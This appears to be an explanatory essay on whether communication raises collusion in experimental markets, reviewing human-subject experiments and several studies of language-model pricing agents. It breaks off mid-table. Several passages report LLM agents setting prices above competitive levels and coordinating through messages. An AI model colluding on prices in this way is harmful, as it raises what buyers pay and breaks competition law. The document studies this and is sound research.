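# Does Letting AI Agents Talk to Each Other Make Them Collude More?

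## What collusion is and how the effect of talk is measured

Collusion is coordination among sellers to keep prices above the competitive level. Economists often study it in small artificial markets. Each round, two sellers choose their prices, then learn what the other charged and what they themselves earned. To measure how much talk contributes to collusion, economists compare prices when the sellers can't communicate with prices when they can write to each other in a chat window before each round, keeping everything else the same.

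For decades the sellers in such markets were people, but since 2023 researchers have also used AI agents. An AI agent here is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to answer written instructions in writing) that repeatedly sets prices, quantities or bids and sometimes sends messages. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that human sellers earn more when they can talk, in markets with two, four, six and eight sellers. Comparing markets with and without talk is harder to interpret for AI agents, because they can set high prices without communicating, even when their goods are identical, according to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026).

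### Markets and benchmarks

In a Bertrand market, sellers choose prices, and buyers decide how much to buy from each seller. In a Cournot market, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Colluding therefore means charging more in a Bertrand market and producing less in a Cournot market.

Both kinds of market have two reference prices. The competitive benchmark, also called the static Nash price, is the price that results when each seller maximizes its own profit in a single round, given what the others are doing. The joint-profit price, or monopoly price, is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. Collusive prices fall between the two.

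The gap between the competitive price and the joint-profit price depends on the market's rules. In Fonseca and Normann's Bertrand market, 300 buyers each want one unit, will pay up to 100 for it, and buy from the cheapest seller. Production costs nothing. If a seller charges much more than zero, a rival can charge slightly less and take every customer, so the competitive benchmark is practically zero, while the joint-profit price is 100. When products differ a little, a seller who charges more than its rival keeps some customers, so the competitive benchmark is above cost.

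The competitive benchmark can depend on whether sellers choose quantities (Cournot) or prices (Bertrand), even when demand and costs are the same. Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, review an experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler in which four sellers faced identical demand and costs in both kinds of market. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, was 151 in both, but the competitive benchmark was 76.5 in the Cournot market and 39.25 in the Bertrand market. A price of 80 would therefore be close to competitive in the Cournot market but more than a third of the way from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly price in the Bertrand market.

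### The collusion index

To compare such markets, researchers place the observed price on a common scale:

collusion index = (observed − competitive) / (joint-profit − competitive)

A value of 0 means the sellers are at the competitive benchmark, and 1 means they do as well as a monopolist. A negative value means they compete harder than at the benchmark.

The market that matters most for AI agents comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who built it to study an older kind of learning program. Two sellers offer slightly different products at a cost of 1 per unit, and buyers can also walk away. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gives its benchmarks as 1.473 and 1.925. Rounded, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-profit price 1.93. Suppose the sellers charge 1.70:

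(1.70 − 1.47) / (1.93 − 1.47) = 0.23 / 0.46 = 0.50

They have gone half the way from competition to monopoly.

The same formula works with profits in place of prices, and Calvano and colleagues use it that way. The two versions need not agree. In this market, with prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units and earns (p₁ − 1) on each. If both charge the competitive price, each makes about 22.3 per round. At the joint-profit price each makes about 33.7, and at 1.70 about 30.4. The profit index is then 8.1 / 11.4, or 0.71, for exactly the behaviour that scores 0.50 on price. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the top, so sellers who go half the distance collect well over half the money.

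The price index and the profit index can have opposite signs. In one set of three-seller Bertrand markets that Suetens and Potters review, the average price index was 0.09 and the average profit index was −0.25. The price average includes sellers who set high prices and sold nothing. A price index from one experiment is therefore hard to compare meaningfully with a profit index from another.

### Why a high price does not prove collusion

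Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by the strategies behind a price. Sellers collude when each rewards the others for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting. Prices can also be high without collusion, as in Harrington's example of a government that imposes a price floor.

Harrington illustrates this with a market in which two firms can each charge a low or a high price. The first number in each cell is firm I's profit and the second is firm II's.

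| | Firm II: low price | Firm II: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I: low price** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **Firm I: high price** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

In a single round, the low price is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both charge it and earn 2, although both would earn 4 at the high price. Now suppose the rounds repeat, and each firm charges the high price until someone undercuts, then the low price forever. A firm that undercuts earns 6 instead of 4 once, a gain of 2, but earns 2 instead of 4 in every later round. If a firm values each round at a fraction d of the one before, that future loss is worth 2d/(1 − d) today. When d is at least one half, the loss is at least as large as the gain, so the firms can keep the price high without a contract.

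This is why economists look for punishment as well as high prices. Sellers who charge too much because they have not learned that a lower price would earn them more are making a mistake that a rival could exploit. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier Cournot study by Waltman and Kaymak, whose learning programs produced less than the competitive quantity. The programs produced even less when they could not remember past rounds and gave no weight to future ones. A program cannot punish a price cut it does not remember, so the high prices in that study may well have come from bad learning.

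The same doubt applies to small experiments with AI agents. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a Cournot-style market in which two agents decided how much to make of each of two products. Under a neutrally worded instruction, each agent came to dominate one product within two rounds. Jain and Kiran call this market division, a classic form of collusion, but it could also be ordinary specialisation. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because it lasted ten rounds and did not test what happens when one agent breaks the pattern.

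Much of the research on AI agents uses a looser definition, and "collusion" sometimes means only a high price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) counts prices above the competitive level as algorithmic collusion if learning programs produce them without a human having designed that outcome, though it also looks for punishment.

### Tacit collusion, explicit collusion and the law

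Sellers can arrive at a reward-and-punishment scheme through tacit or explicit collusion. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages; each watches the others' prices and sets its own in response. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability to coordinate without an explicit agreement. In explicit collusion, the sellers exchange messages about what to charge or sell.

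Buyers may pay the same whether collusion is tacit or explicit, but courts treat the two very differently. American cartel law rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which judges read as a ban on agreements between competitors. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty likewise prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Harrington explains that high prices and collusion itself are legal in the United States, but the process of agreeing to collude is illegal, and plaintiffs almost always need evidence of communication to prove it. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, attributes the courts' view to two practical difficulties, not to a belief that tacit collusion is harmless. The first is proof. Two petrol stations that raise prices on the same day may be colluding, or both may be paying more for fuel, and the prices look the same either way. The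 second is remedy. A court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore what its competitors are likely to do, and setting prices itself or banning firms from publishing them would do more harm than the collusion. A ban on negotiating prices with a rival avoids both problems, because the messages are evidence and buyers lose nothing when the negotiations stop.

Pricing software has complicated this arrangement. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competing hotels do not form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. On July 29, 2026 the Third Circuit let a similar claim stand against Atlantic City casino hotels. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels fed private data into shared Cendyn software and followed its recommendations about nine times in ten. According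 to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, the court accepted that such software can help rivals coordinate without communicating directly. Sethi would go further and treat tacit collusion by algorithms as unlawful, arguing that a court can test a program in a simulated market and order a firm to stop using it, which removes both practical difficulties. In *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Brambilla (2025) sees a gap in Europe's Article 101 where self-learning programs coordinate prices with no agreement between the firms that use them.

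### The gain from talk

Communication matters much less in economic theory than in law. The messages in these experiments are cheap talk: they cost nothing to send, do not bind anyone and do not change payoffs directly. A seller who has promised to charge the high price gains just as much from undercutting as one who has promised nothing. Fonseca and Normann calculate that collusion among n sellers can last in their market only if each seller puts a weight of at least (n − 1)/n on the next round, which is one half for two sellers and three quarters for four. This minimum is the same whether or not the sellers can exchange messages.

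Talk might help sellers settle on one plan. A repeated market has many stable outcomes, from full competition to monopoly prices, and sellers who can't communicate have to find a common one by trial and error. If they can chat, one seller can propose a price and the others can say they will stick to it. Most economists find this plausible, but they can't tell from theory how large the effect should be, so they have to measure it.

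The quantity to measure is the gain from talk, which is the price or profit with a channel minus the price or profit without one, all else equal. A channel is any way for sellers to send each other messages apart from their market actions. Suppose that AI agents with a chat window charge 1.70 in the earlier market with benchmarks of 1.47 and 1.93. Their index is 0.50, but we can't tell from this alone how much the chat window contributed. If the same agents charge 1.47 without the chat window, the channel accounts for the whole 0.50. If they charge 1.65 without it, their index was already 0.39, and talk has added only 0.11.

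The gain from talk is also limited by how much agents collude in silence. If agents already reach 1.93 without talking, talk can add almost nothing, so a gain near zero among them would be weak evidence that a communication channel is harmless among agents that compete when silent.

Measuring the effect of talk requires comparing sellers who can talk with sellers who can't, all else equal. Records of real cartels don't allow this comparison, because they cover only the cartels that formed, got caught and ended up in court, and nobody knows which of the other firms were really silent. In the laboratory, the experimenter controls whether sellers can talk. Most of Fonseca and Normann's groups played at least twenty rounds in silence and then at least twenty more with a minute of typed chat before each price choice. Prices could have risen in the second half because the sellers had gained experience,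 so one set of groups stayed silent throughout as a check, and another set talked in the first half but not the second.

### How an AI agent is run in such a market

Experiments with AI agents follow the same plan, with a language model in place of each person. Fish and colleagues ran the silent version in the market of Calvano and colleagues, for 300 rounds at a time. In every round, each agent receives a prompt, which is a written instruction with the information it needs to make its decision. The prompt states the goal, to maximise long-run profit, and gives the cost per unit and a price that the agent should not exceed. It then lists all sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, along with the agent's own sales and profits. The agent replies with its reasoning, a price and a note of its "plans and insights". The researchers paste this note into the agent's next prompt because the model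 otherwise retains nothing between rounds. The prompt never includes the formula that turns prices into sales.

An experimenter lets agents talk by adding an optional message field to each agent's output and showing the text to the other sellers before they choose. The silent version leaves the field out. One advantage of using AI agents for this comparison is that each run can start from a blank memory, so no experience carries over from the silent market to the talking one.

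Small differences in an agent's prompt can also change the prices it sets. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed in a few lines. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The first produced clearly higher prices, and Garra found the same difference with another model. Letting agents send messages requires extra instructions, which could shift prices even if the agents never wrote anything useful to each other. Careful experimenters therefore keep the rest of the prompt identical and word the new lines as neutrally as they can.

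The effect of talk also depends on whether it is measured by price or profit. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers traded in a market where buyers also named prices. When the sellers could message each other, they asked for higher prices but made less total profit over thirty rounds.

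## What happens to prices when human sellers can talk

Human sellers charge far more when they can talk than when they can't. Fonseca and Normann measured the difference with 168 students at the University of Exeter, using the market where 300 buyers pay up to 100 and all buy from the cheapest seller. Each student ran one firm in a fixed group and chose a whole-number price every round. Sellers who tied for the lowest price split the buyers, and everyone saw all the prices after each round. The students played for real money and earned an average of £13.71 for about an hour.

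In the main comparison, groups played 29 silent rounds and then 24 rounds with chat. The students knew only that each part would last at least 20 rounds, and that from then on each round had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another. They did not hear about the chat until the silent part was over. Before each round with chat, they had one minute to write whatever they liked to the whole group, except insults or anything that revealed who they were.

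### Prices with two, four, six and eight sellers

The table gives the average selling price, meaning the lowest price in the group, for six groups of each size. Fonseca and Normann left out the first five rounds, when prices were still falling quickly among sellers who could not talk.

| Sellers | Price without chat | Price with chat | Gain from talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
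| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Since the benchmarks are practically zero and 100, dividing a price by 100 gives the collusion index. In this market, the index is the same whether it is calculated from prices or profits, because the sellers' total profit is always 300 times the selling price.

All 24 groups sold at a higher price with chat than without. Practice does not explain the rise, because the average price in the six groups of four that stayed silent throughout only went from 2.8 to 5.7. The six groups of four that had the chat first averaged 89.0 while they could use it, and their prices stayed high after it closed.

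Talking adds the most in groups of four because they have more to gain than pairs and still capture most of it. Two sellers already reach about 50 without talking, so talk can add at most another 50 points. Four sellers who don't talk stay close to the competitive price, which leaves 94 points to gain. But larger groups also find it harder to use the chat well. Pairs captured 87% of their possible gain, groups of four 80%, groups of six 64% and groups of eight 55%.

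The peak at four sellers is less certain than the gain itself. With only six groups of each size, the difference in gain between two and four sellers just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the gains for six and eight sellers are not clearly different from the gain for two. Fonseca and Normann advise reading the pattern qualitatively.

Prices were also split between extremes, which the averages don't show. Groups of six with chat sold at 99 or 100 in about half of the rounds and at 1 or less in about a fifth. Few of these groups agreed on a moderate price. They tried for the highest price and either kept it or ended up far below it.

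Prices fell more often in larger groups and recovered less often. After any one seller lowers the price, all of them have to cooperate to raise it again. Groups of four that sold at 100 in one round did so again in the next round 95% of the time, compared with 78% for groups of eight. Once the price dropped below 99, pairs got back to 100 in the following round 19% of the time, and groups of eight did so 1% of the time.

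This may explain why studies of convicted cartels find no simple link between the number of firms in an industry and how often they form a cartel, even though textbooks say that collusion is easier with fewer firms. Firms that already do well without talking have little reason to risk a fine. Fonseca and Normann worked out which of their groups would have gained enough from talking to cover an expected fine equal to 50 points of price, and groups of four most often would have. Their experiment could not test whether sellers would choose to talk, since the sellers did not decide whether to have a chat window. Real firms do decide, and their decision may itself be informative, since Andres found in a later cartel experiment that a mutual agreement to meet already predicts a strong rise in prices.

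### When collusion can last

With or without talk, collusion in this market can last only if each seller puts a weight of at least (n − 1)/n on the next round. Suppose n sellers all charge 100. Together they take in 30,000 per round, so each earns 30,000/n. A seller who undercuts slightly gets almost 30,000 once, then earns nothing if the others respond with a permanent price war.

Let d be that weight, which in the laboratory is the probability that there will be a next round. Keeping the agreement is worth

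(30,000/n) · (1 + d + d² + …) = 30,000 / [n(1 − d)]

This has to be at least 30,000, the value of cheating:

30,000 / [n(1 − d)] ≥ 30,000

n(1 − d) ≤ 1

d ≥ (n − 1)/n

The minimum continuation probability is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.75 for four, 0.833 for six and 0.875 for eight. Fonseca and Normann used 5/6, or 0.833, which is above the minimum for two and four sellers, equal to it for six, and below it for eight.

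After each round, the game continues with probability 5/6, so a group of eight sellers can expect six rounds, including the current one. Keeping to a price of 100 earns each seller 3,750 per round, or 22,500 over six rounds, while charging 99 earns 29,700 in a single round. A seller who cares only about money should therefore undercut the others. Yet groups of eight with chat sold at 55 on average.

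Part of the explanation is that the 20 opening rounds were certain to take place, whereas the condition assumes that any round could be the last. At the start of the chat phase, a group of eight could expect about 25 rounds, so keeping to 100 looked worth 93,750 to each seller if the others did the same. By this count, cheating becomes the better choice only in round 19.

In strict theory, if everyone can see that the agreement will collapse in round 19, sellers profit by cheating in round 18, and therefore in round 17, and so on back to the beginning. Whole-number prices still leave room for a little collusion, but nothing near 100. Students an hour into an experiment probably don't reason this way, because it takes many steps and each step assumes that all seven rivals are reasoning the same way.

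Prices over time partly fit this account. Groups of eight were the only ones whose chat prices clearly fell over time, and they averaged 38.7 in the last five rounds, nearly all of which came after the certain rounds. But 38.7 is still far above zero, and groups of four, which easily meet the condition, also averaged only 63.0 in those rounds. One group of eight sold at 100 for twelve rounds and then broke down well before the certain rounds ran out. Someone undercut three rounds in a row, and the others let it pass. Two sellers then retaliated with a price of zero, but the group never got back to 100.

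Sellers who can talk may keep prices up for some time even where perfectly calculating sellers could not sustain the agreement, but incentives can still matter. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) put people in groups of four and had them choose repeatedly between cooperating, which stands for keeping the price high, and defecting. Cooperation succeeded only if everyone took part. Each person played twenty of these games, and in the last ten the group could chat before each game began.

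When each game had a 3/4 chance of continuing after every round, chat greatly increased cooperation. In the last five games, people cooperated in 81% of decisions after the opening round, compared with 0.6% in sessions without chat. Vespa and colleagues then lowered the chance to 1/2, where cooperation is barely an equilibrium because defecting is better for anyone who isn't completely certain that all three others will cooperate. With the same chat, 30% still cooperated in the opening round, but only 4% did so afterwards.

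Their participants had much more practice than Fonseca and Normann's Exeter students, who went through the chat phase only once. They also talked only before each game, while the Exeter students could talk before every round and repair a broken agreement. Both differences probably help explain why eight sellers in Exeter could hold a price of 55 while these groups of four could not keep prices up. The Exeter students seem not to have learned yet how fragile their agreement was.

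### Why messages that bind nobody work

If talk changes neither the payoffs nor the condition for stable collusion, it must change what sellers expect of each other or how they feel about cheating.

One explanation is that talking helps sellers coordinate. The market has many stable outcomes, and silent sellers can only suggest one through the prices they set. Some of Fonseca and Normann's sellers seem to have tried this. Silent groups of eight posted an average price of 29.4 but sold at 1.1, because some sellers set high prices that others did not follow. No silent group, including the pairs, ever sold at 100. With chat, every seller in 14 of the 24 groups set a price of 100 in the first round.

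Theorists disagree about whether talk should help sellers keep prices high. Two friends who want to meet have no reason to lie about where they are going. But sellers want the others to charge 100 whether they plan to match that price or undercut it. They would send the same message either way, so a careful reader should learn nothing from it.

Talk could even make collusion harder. Sellers keep to an agreed price because they fear that undercutting it will start a price war. But a price war hurts everyone, and sellers who can talk can agree to call it off. If they all expect to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters them. Fonseca and Normann found a lot of forgiveness. In 19 cases someone broke a common price of 100 by charging 99, and in 8 of them the price was still at least 99 in the next round. But average prices stayed high, so forgiveness seems to have saved more agreements than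 it ruined.

A second explanation is that talk makes people more confident that others will cooperate. Vespa and colleagues show why that matters more in a larger group. In one version of their game, cooperating with a single partner is worth trying if the partner is at least 33% likely to cooperate. With three partners and the same rewards, all three have to cooperate, so each must be at least 69% likely to do so (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33). Without chat, people cooperated in 45% of the later decisions in pairs and in 0.6% of those in groups of four. Chat almost closed this gap, which is similar to the fall from 50.4 to 6.0 in Fonseca and Normann's silent markets.

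Bruttel and Petrishcheva measured this confidence directly in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?* (2024). They had 144 people play a prisoner's dilemma once without chat, and once with a new partner after five minutes of chat. Two people who cooperated got 50 each, and two who defected got 20 each. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other person got 10. Chat raised the cooperation rate from 44% to 64%. Before and after the chat, participants guessed what their partner would do and rated how certain they were. Their average certainty rose from 77% to 89%.

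After the chat, participants overestimated how likely their partners were to cooperate. When Bruttel and Petrishcheva asked them for a probability, they answered 79% on average, but only 64% cooperated. Messages can evidently raise trust more than trustworthiness. In a repeated market, that may not matter much at first, because trust gets everyone to try the high price.

Confidence in a partner can't fully explain why people cooperate, though. In Bruttel and Petrishcheva's game, the partners never met again, and defecting paid more whatever the other person did. A player certain of a cooperative partner could get 80 by defecting or 50 by cooperating, so neither coordination nor certainty gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

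Many people dislike breaking their word, so promising to cooperate gives them a new reason to do it. Talk may also make the other person seem less like a stranger. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tried to separate these effects in face-to-face conversations, which raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributes roughly 74% of the increase to people judging how cooperative their partner was and acting on that judgement, and the rest to promises and reduced social distance. The shares are probably different in anonymous chat, where people have no face or voice to judge.

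The experiment by Vespa and colleagues suggests that promises alone do little to sustain a cartel. When the continuation probability was lowered to 1/2, 30% cooperated in the opening round and almost nobody did later. Cooperation should not have fallen so much if people kept to agreements mainly because they had given their word. For repeated markets, the best-supported account is that talk gives sellers a common plan and enough confidence to start it, and that the plan lasts if cheating would cost them future profits.

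### When sellers cannot see each other's prices

In the repeated games described so far, people found out after each round whether the others had all cooperated. Sellers in real markets often can't tell whether their rivals are keeping to an agreement, because large customers negotiate discounts in private. A seller whose sales drop may not know whether a rival has cut its price or demand has fallen. If sellers retaliated after every bad month, the agreement would collapse, but they have to retaliate sometimes to deter cheating.

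Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, show that talk can help sellers detect secret price cuts as well as choose a plan. In their model, each seller sees only its own sales. When all the sellers charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together because they face the same changes in demand. When one secretly cuts its price, its sales follow the others' less closely. No seller can see this from its own sales, but if they all report their sales to each other, they can compare the reports and start a price war when the reports are inconsistent.

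The reports are cheap talk, so a seller who undercuts the agreed price can also lie about its sales. But to avoid detection, it must report a number consistent with its rivals' sales, which its price cut has made harder to guess. A seller who has kept to the agreed price does best by reporting truthfully, because its own sales are its best clue to what its rivals sold. Awaya and Krishna prove that under certain conditions sellers who exchange such reports can get close to the monopoly profit, while sellers who can't communicate always fall short of it by a definite amount.

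Here the messages make new outcomes possible, unlike under the condition derived earlier, where the possible outcomes are the same with and without messages. The messages are also about past sales, so the sellers might never mention future prices.

Experiments support the premise that hidden prices make silent collusion harder. In *Collusion with secret price cuts*, Feinberg and Snyder (2002) found that players with imperfect information colluded less than players with full information. Those with imperfect information mostly settled on the competitive outcome instead of using the cycles of collusion and punishment that theory allows. Fonseca and Normann's sellers saw every price, so their experiment could not measure any gain from better monitoring. Talk might therefore add more in a market with secret discounts than their figures suggest, although sellers there would also have more trouble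 keeping their agreements.

### Markets where sellers choose quantities

In Fonseca and Normann's market, a seller who undercuts by a single unit takes every customer. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) repeated the comparison in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, using a Cournot market, where competition is milder. The price was 100 minus total output, so colluding meant producing less, and each unit cost 1 to make. The 180 participants in Düsseldorf played in groups of two, four or six, and each group either had the chat window throughout or never had it.

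| Sellers | Competitive output per seller | Without chat | With chat | Joint-profit output per seller | Gain in total profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 24.8 | 24.75 | 168 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 12.38 | 841 |
| 6 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 9.0 | 8.25 | 1,308 |

With chat, sellers came close to the output that maximizes joint profit at every group size. On the profit index, silent groups scored 0.31 with two sellers, −0.03 with four and −0.17 with six, while groups with chat scored 0.92, 0.93 and 0.87. The gain from chat kept rising through six sellers because larger groups did worse in silence but almost as well with chat.

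The sellers also had to work out what to agree on. In the Bertrand market, a price of 100 is an obvious target, but nobody told the Cournot sellers that their joint profit would be highest if each produced 25, 12 or 8 units, depending on group size. Sellers who could chat usually found the target anyway. With chat, all members were within one unit of it in 67% of rounds in groups of four and 49% in groups of six. This never happened in silent groups of those sizes.

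Fonseca and colleagues suggest that large groups sustained collusion better in the Cournot market because cheating does less damage there. When six sellers produce the joint-profit output, each earns about 408 per round. A seller who cheats as profitably as possible earns about 834, while the other five still earn about 238 each. In the Bertrand market, the cheat's profit rises from 5,000 to 29,700 and the others earn nothing. Stable collusion therefore requires less weight on the future in the Cournot market, at 0.53 for two sellers, 0.61 for four and 0.67 for six. The continuation probability was again 5/6, well above all three thresholds. In both experiments, talk raised profits at every group size tested, but how the gain varied with the number of sellers depended on the market.

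The pattern is not settled even among Cournot experiments. In *Pre-play communication in Cournot competition*, Waichman, Requate and Siang (2010) compared two sellers with three and found that communication had a larger effect with two. The Düsseldorf results would suggest the opposite, though going from two sellers to three is a small change.

### Earlier experiments and meta-analyses

In an earlier experiment, *The effects of market organization on conspiracies in restraint of trade*, Isaac, Ramey and Williams (1984) let sellers talk face to face before each posted a fixed price. Fonseca and Normann cite this experiment as evidence that talk among all the sellers can keep prices higher permanently, while one-sided announcements tend to lose their effect.

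Psychologists have studied the same question outside markets in social dilemmas, games where each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect by psychology's usual standards. Talking face to face had a much stronger effect (1.21) than writing (0.46).

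Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups, which fits the Cournot results better than the Bertrand ones, but he had data on few large groups. A much bigger meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which people decide how much to pay towards something that benefits the whole group. It finds that communication, rewards and punishments are the features that increase cooperation most, but finds only inconsistent evidence that group size matters.

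These games show that talk helps people cooperate in general, but they are weaker evidence of how much it affects prices. Fonseca and Normann's students communicated only by typing, yet chat still moved groups of four from 6 to 81 on a 100-point scale. They could chat freely for a minute before every round, which is more communication than many older experiments with written messages allowed.

### Students and managers

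Almost all of this evidence comes from students, who may not set prices the way sales managers do. Managers have experience with competitors and might be better at colluding, whether or not they can exchange messages.

Without communication, managers seem to collude more than students, at least in Malaysia. In *Managers and students playing Cournot*, Waichman, Requate and Siang (2011) found that Malaysian managers colluded significantly more than Malaysian students in markets with two and three sellers. But German students also colluded more than Malaysian students, so country can matter as well as whether the participants are students or managers. In the three-seller markets of *A Cournot Experiment with Managers and Students* (2010), by the same researchers, German students and Malaysian managers both behaved quite close to the competitive benchmark, while Malaysian students competed harder.

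Talk appears to narrow the gap between students and managers, depending on the kind of talk. In *Communication in Cournot competition*, Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014) let both groups communicate through either ready-made messages or free chat. With ready-made messages, the managers colluded more than the students, producing less. With free chat, the researchers found no difference between the groups. The managers behaved much the same under both systems, while the students colluded slightly better when they could write freely.

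Fonseca and Normann let sellers chat freely, so their prices with talk may carry over to managers reasonably well. It is more doubtful that their prices without talk do. If managers do better than students without talk and equally well with free chat, then experiments with students overstate the gain from talk. The evidence for this is thin, since in the 2010 version of the communication study, talk narrowed the difference between students and managers with three sellers but widened it with two. Also, no manager in these experiments risked a fine for writing to a competitor.

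## Which messages raise prices

Sellers who can chat freely can propose a price, promise to keep to it, threaten anyone who undercuts it and complain when someone does. Comparing markets with and without chat shows that chat raises prices, but not which of these messages raises them. To find out, some experimenters have restricted what sellers can write or sorted the chats by content.

### Price announcements

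The most limited message in these experiments is a price announcement, which contains only the price a seller intends to charge and is not binding. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared announcements with silence and with free chat among 242 students at Chapman University in California.

The market had 150 simulated buyers who each wanted one unit, with the most they would pay ranging from 150 down to 1. Together, the sellers could make 24 units at a cost of 10 each, and any further units cost 54 each. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 102. Every round, each seller chose a price and the maximum number of units it would sell. In the announcement condition, the sellers could first simultaneously announce one price each. In the chat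 condition, they had 60 seconds to write to each other. Groups stayed together for at least 40 rounds.

The table shows average prices in rounds 21 to 40, when the sellers knew the market well. A dash marks a combination that Harrington and colleagues did not test.

| Sellers | No messages | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, equal costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| 2, unequal costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
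| 3, equal costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | – |
| 4, equal costs | – | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Chat raised prices close to the joint-profit level in every kind of group that had it. Announcements raised prices much less, and hardly at all with three or four sellers.

Among pairs with equal costs, the average of 79.5 combines two main outcomes. Five of the twelve pairs settled on identical high prices, and another five stayed near the competitive price apart from a few failed attempts to raise it. Pairs that could make announcements matched prices above the competitive level in 45% of these rounds, compared with 18% for silent pairs and over 90% for pairs with chat. With so few pairs, the difference in average price between announcements and silence is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Four pairs with announcements earned higher and steadier profits than any silent pair, which is better evidence that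 announcements help.

When costs were unequal, announcements raised the average price significantly, but the sellers rarely matched prices and their profits were no steadier. Harrington and colleagues suspect that the higher average came from failed attempts to collude, in which one seller raised its price and the other did not follow.

Sellers with different costs have to agree on how to divide sales as well as on a price. For example, if the seller with higher costs insists on 60% of sales, both could charge 102, at which buyers want 48 units, and the seller with lower costs could stop at 19 units and leave 29 to its rival. Sellers who can only announce prices can't propose that 19-unit limit. Sellers who could chat found several ways to divide sales. In one pair, the high-cost seller charged 82 and sold only 42 units, which left 18 buyers for its rival at a price of 90, and each earned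 exactly 1,440 per round. Another pair took turns selling alone at 102. Seven of the twelve pairs charged the same price near 102. But one pair that could chat took turns selling at 145, far above the price that maximizes joint profit, and earned very little.

Three sellers with equal costs have no such problem, since one price would suit them all. Harrington and colleagues attribute the sellers' failure to what each believes about the others' beliefs. In a pair, a seller who announces 102 has to convince only one rival. With three sellers, the second may believe the announcement but doubt that the third does, and one doubter is enough to make 102 a losing price. In a chat, the second and third sellers can both reply that they agree, and everyone can see the replies.

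This result fits half a dozen earlier experiments summarised by Harrington and colleagues, in which announcements raised prices at first, but prices then fell back to, or just above, the level without messages. They find it puzzling that advance price announcements seem to have helped airlines coordinate, since airlines' costs differ far more than these students' did.

### Threats and promises

A price announcement also leaves out what will happen to a seller who breaks the plan. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) designed a game in which a plan is worth keeping only if it comes with the right threat. Two sellers each choose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. The tables give one seller's earnings, and the game is the same for its rival.

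| Own price in period 1 | Rival: low | Rival: medium | Rival: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 15 | 54 | 54 |
| **Medium** | −24 | 45 | 114 |
| **High** | −24 | −24 | 60 |

| Own price in period 2 | Rival: low | Rival: medium | Rival: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| **Medium** | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| **High** | 4 | 4 | 120 |

Period 1 is an ordinary price war. The best response to a high price is a medium one, the best response to a medium price is a low one, and both sellers would end up at low if the game ended after period 1. Period 2 represents the rest of a long relationship. A seller does best in period 2 by matching its rival's price, so the pair can settle at low, medium or high and use that choice to reward or punish what happened in period 1.

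Suppose they agree to charge the high price in both periods, and one of them considers charging the medium price in period 1 instead.

- Both keep the agreement: 60 + 120 = 180
- One cheats and both then charge the low price: 114 + 30 = 144
- One cheats and both then charge the medium price: 114 + 90 = 204
- One cheats and both then charge the high price anyway: 114 + 120 = 234

Cheating leaves a seller worse off only if it is punished with the low price. A threat to respond with the medium price is too weak to deter it, because a seller who cheats would still end up 24 points ahead of an honest one.

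Cooper and Kühn had 346 students at Case Western Reserve University play up to twenty of these two-period games, each with a new partner. Nobody could communicate in the first ten, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in period 1. The students then continued under one of five conditions.

| Condition from game 11 | What sellers could send | Pairs that agreed on period 1 prices | High price in period 1 |
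|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Nothing | – | Almost never |
| Price proposals | Suggested prices for period 1 | 51% | Rose, then almost vanished |
| Conditional menu | Also suggested prices for period 2, one set if both followed the plan and one if they did not | 55% | Rose further, then fell to 12% |
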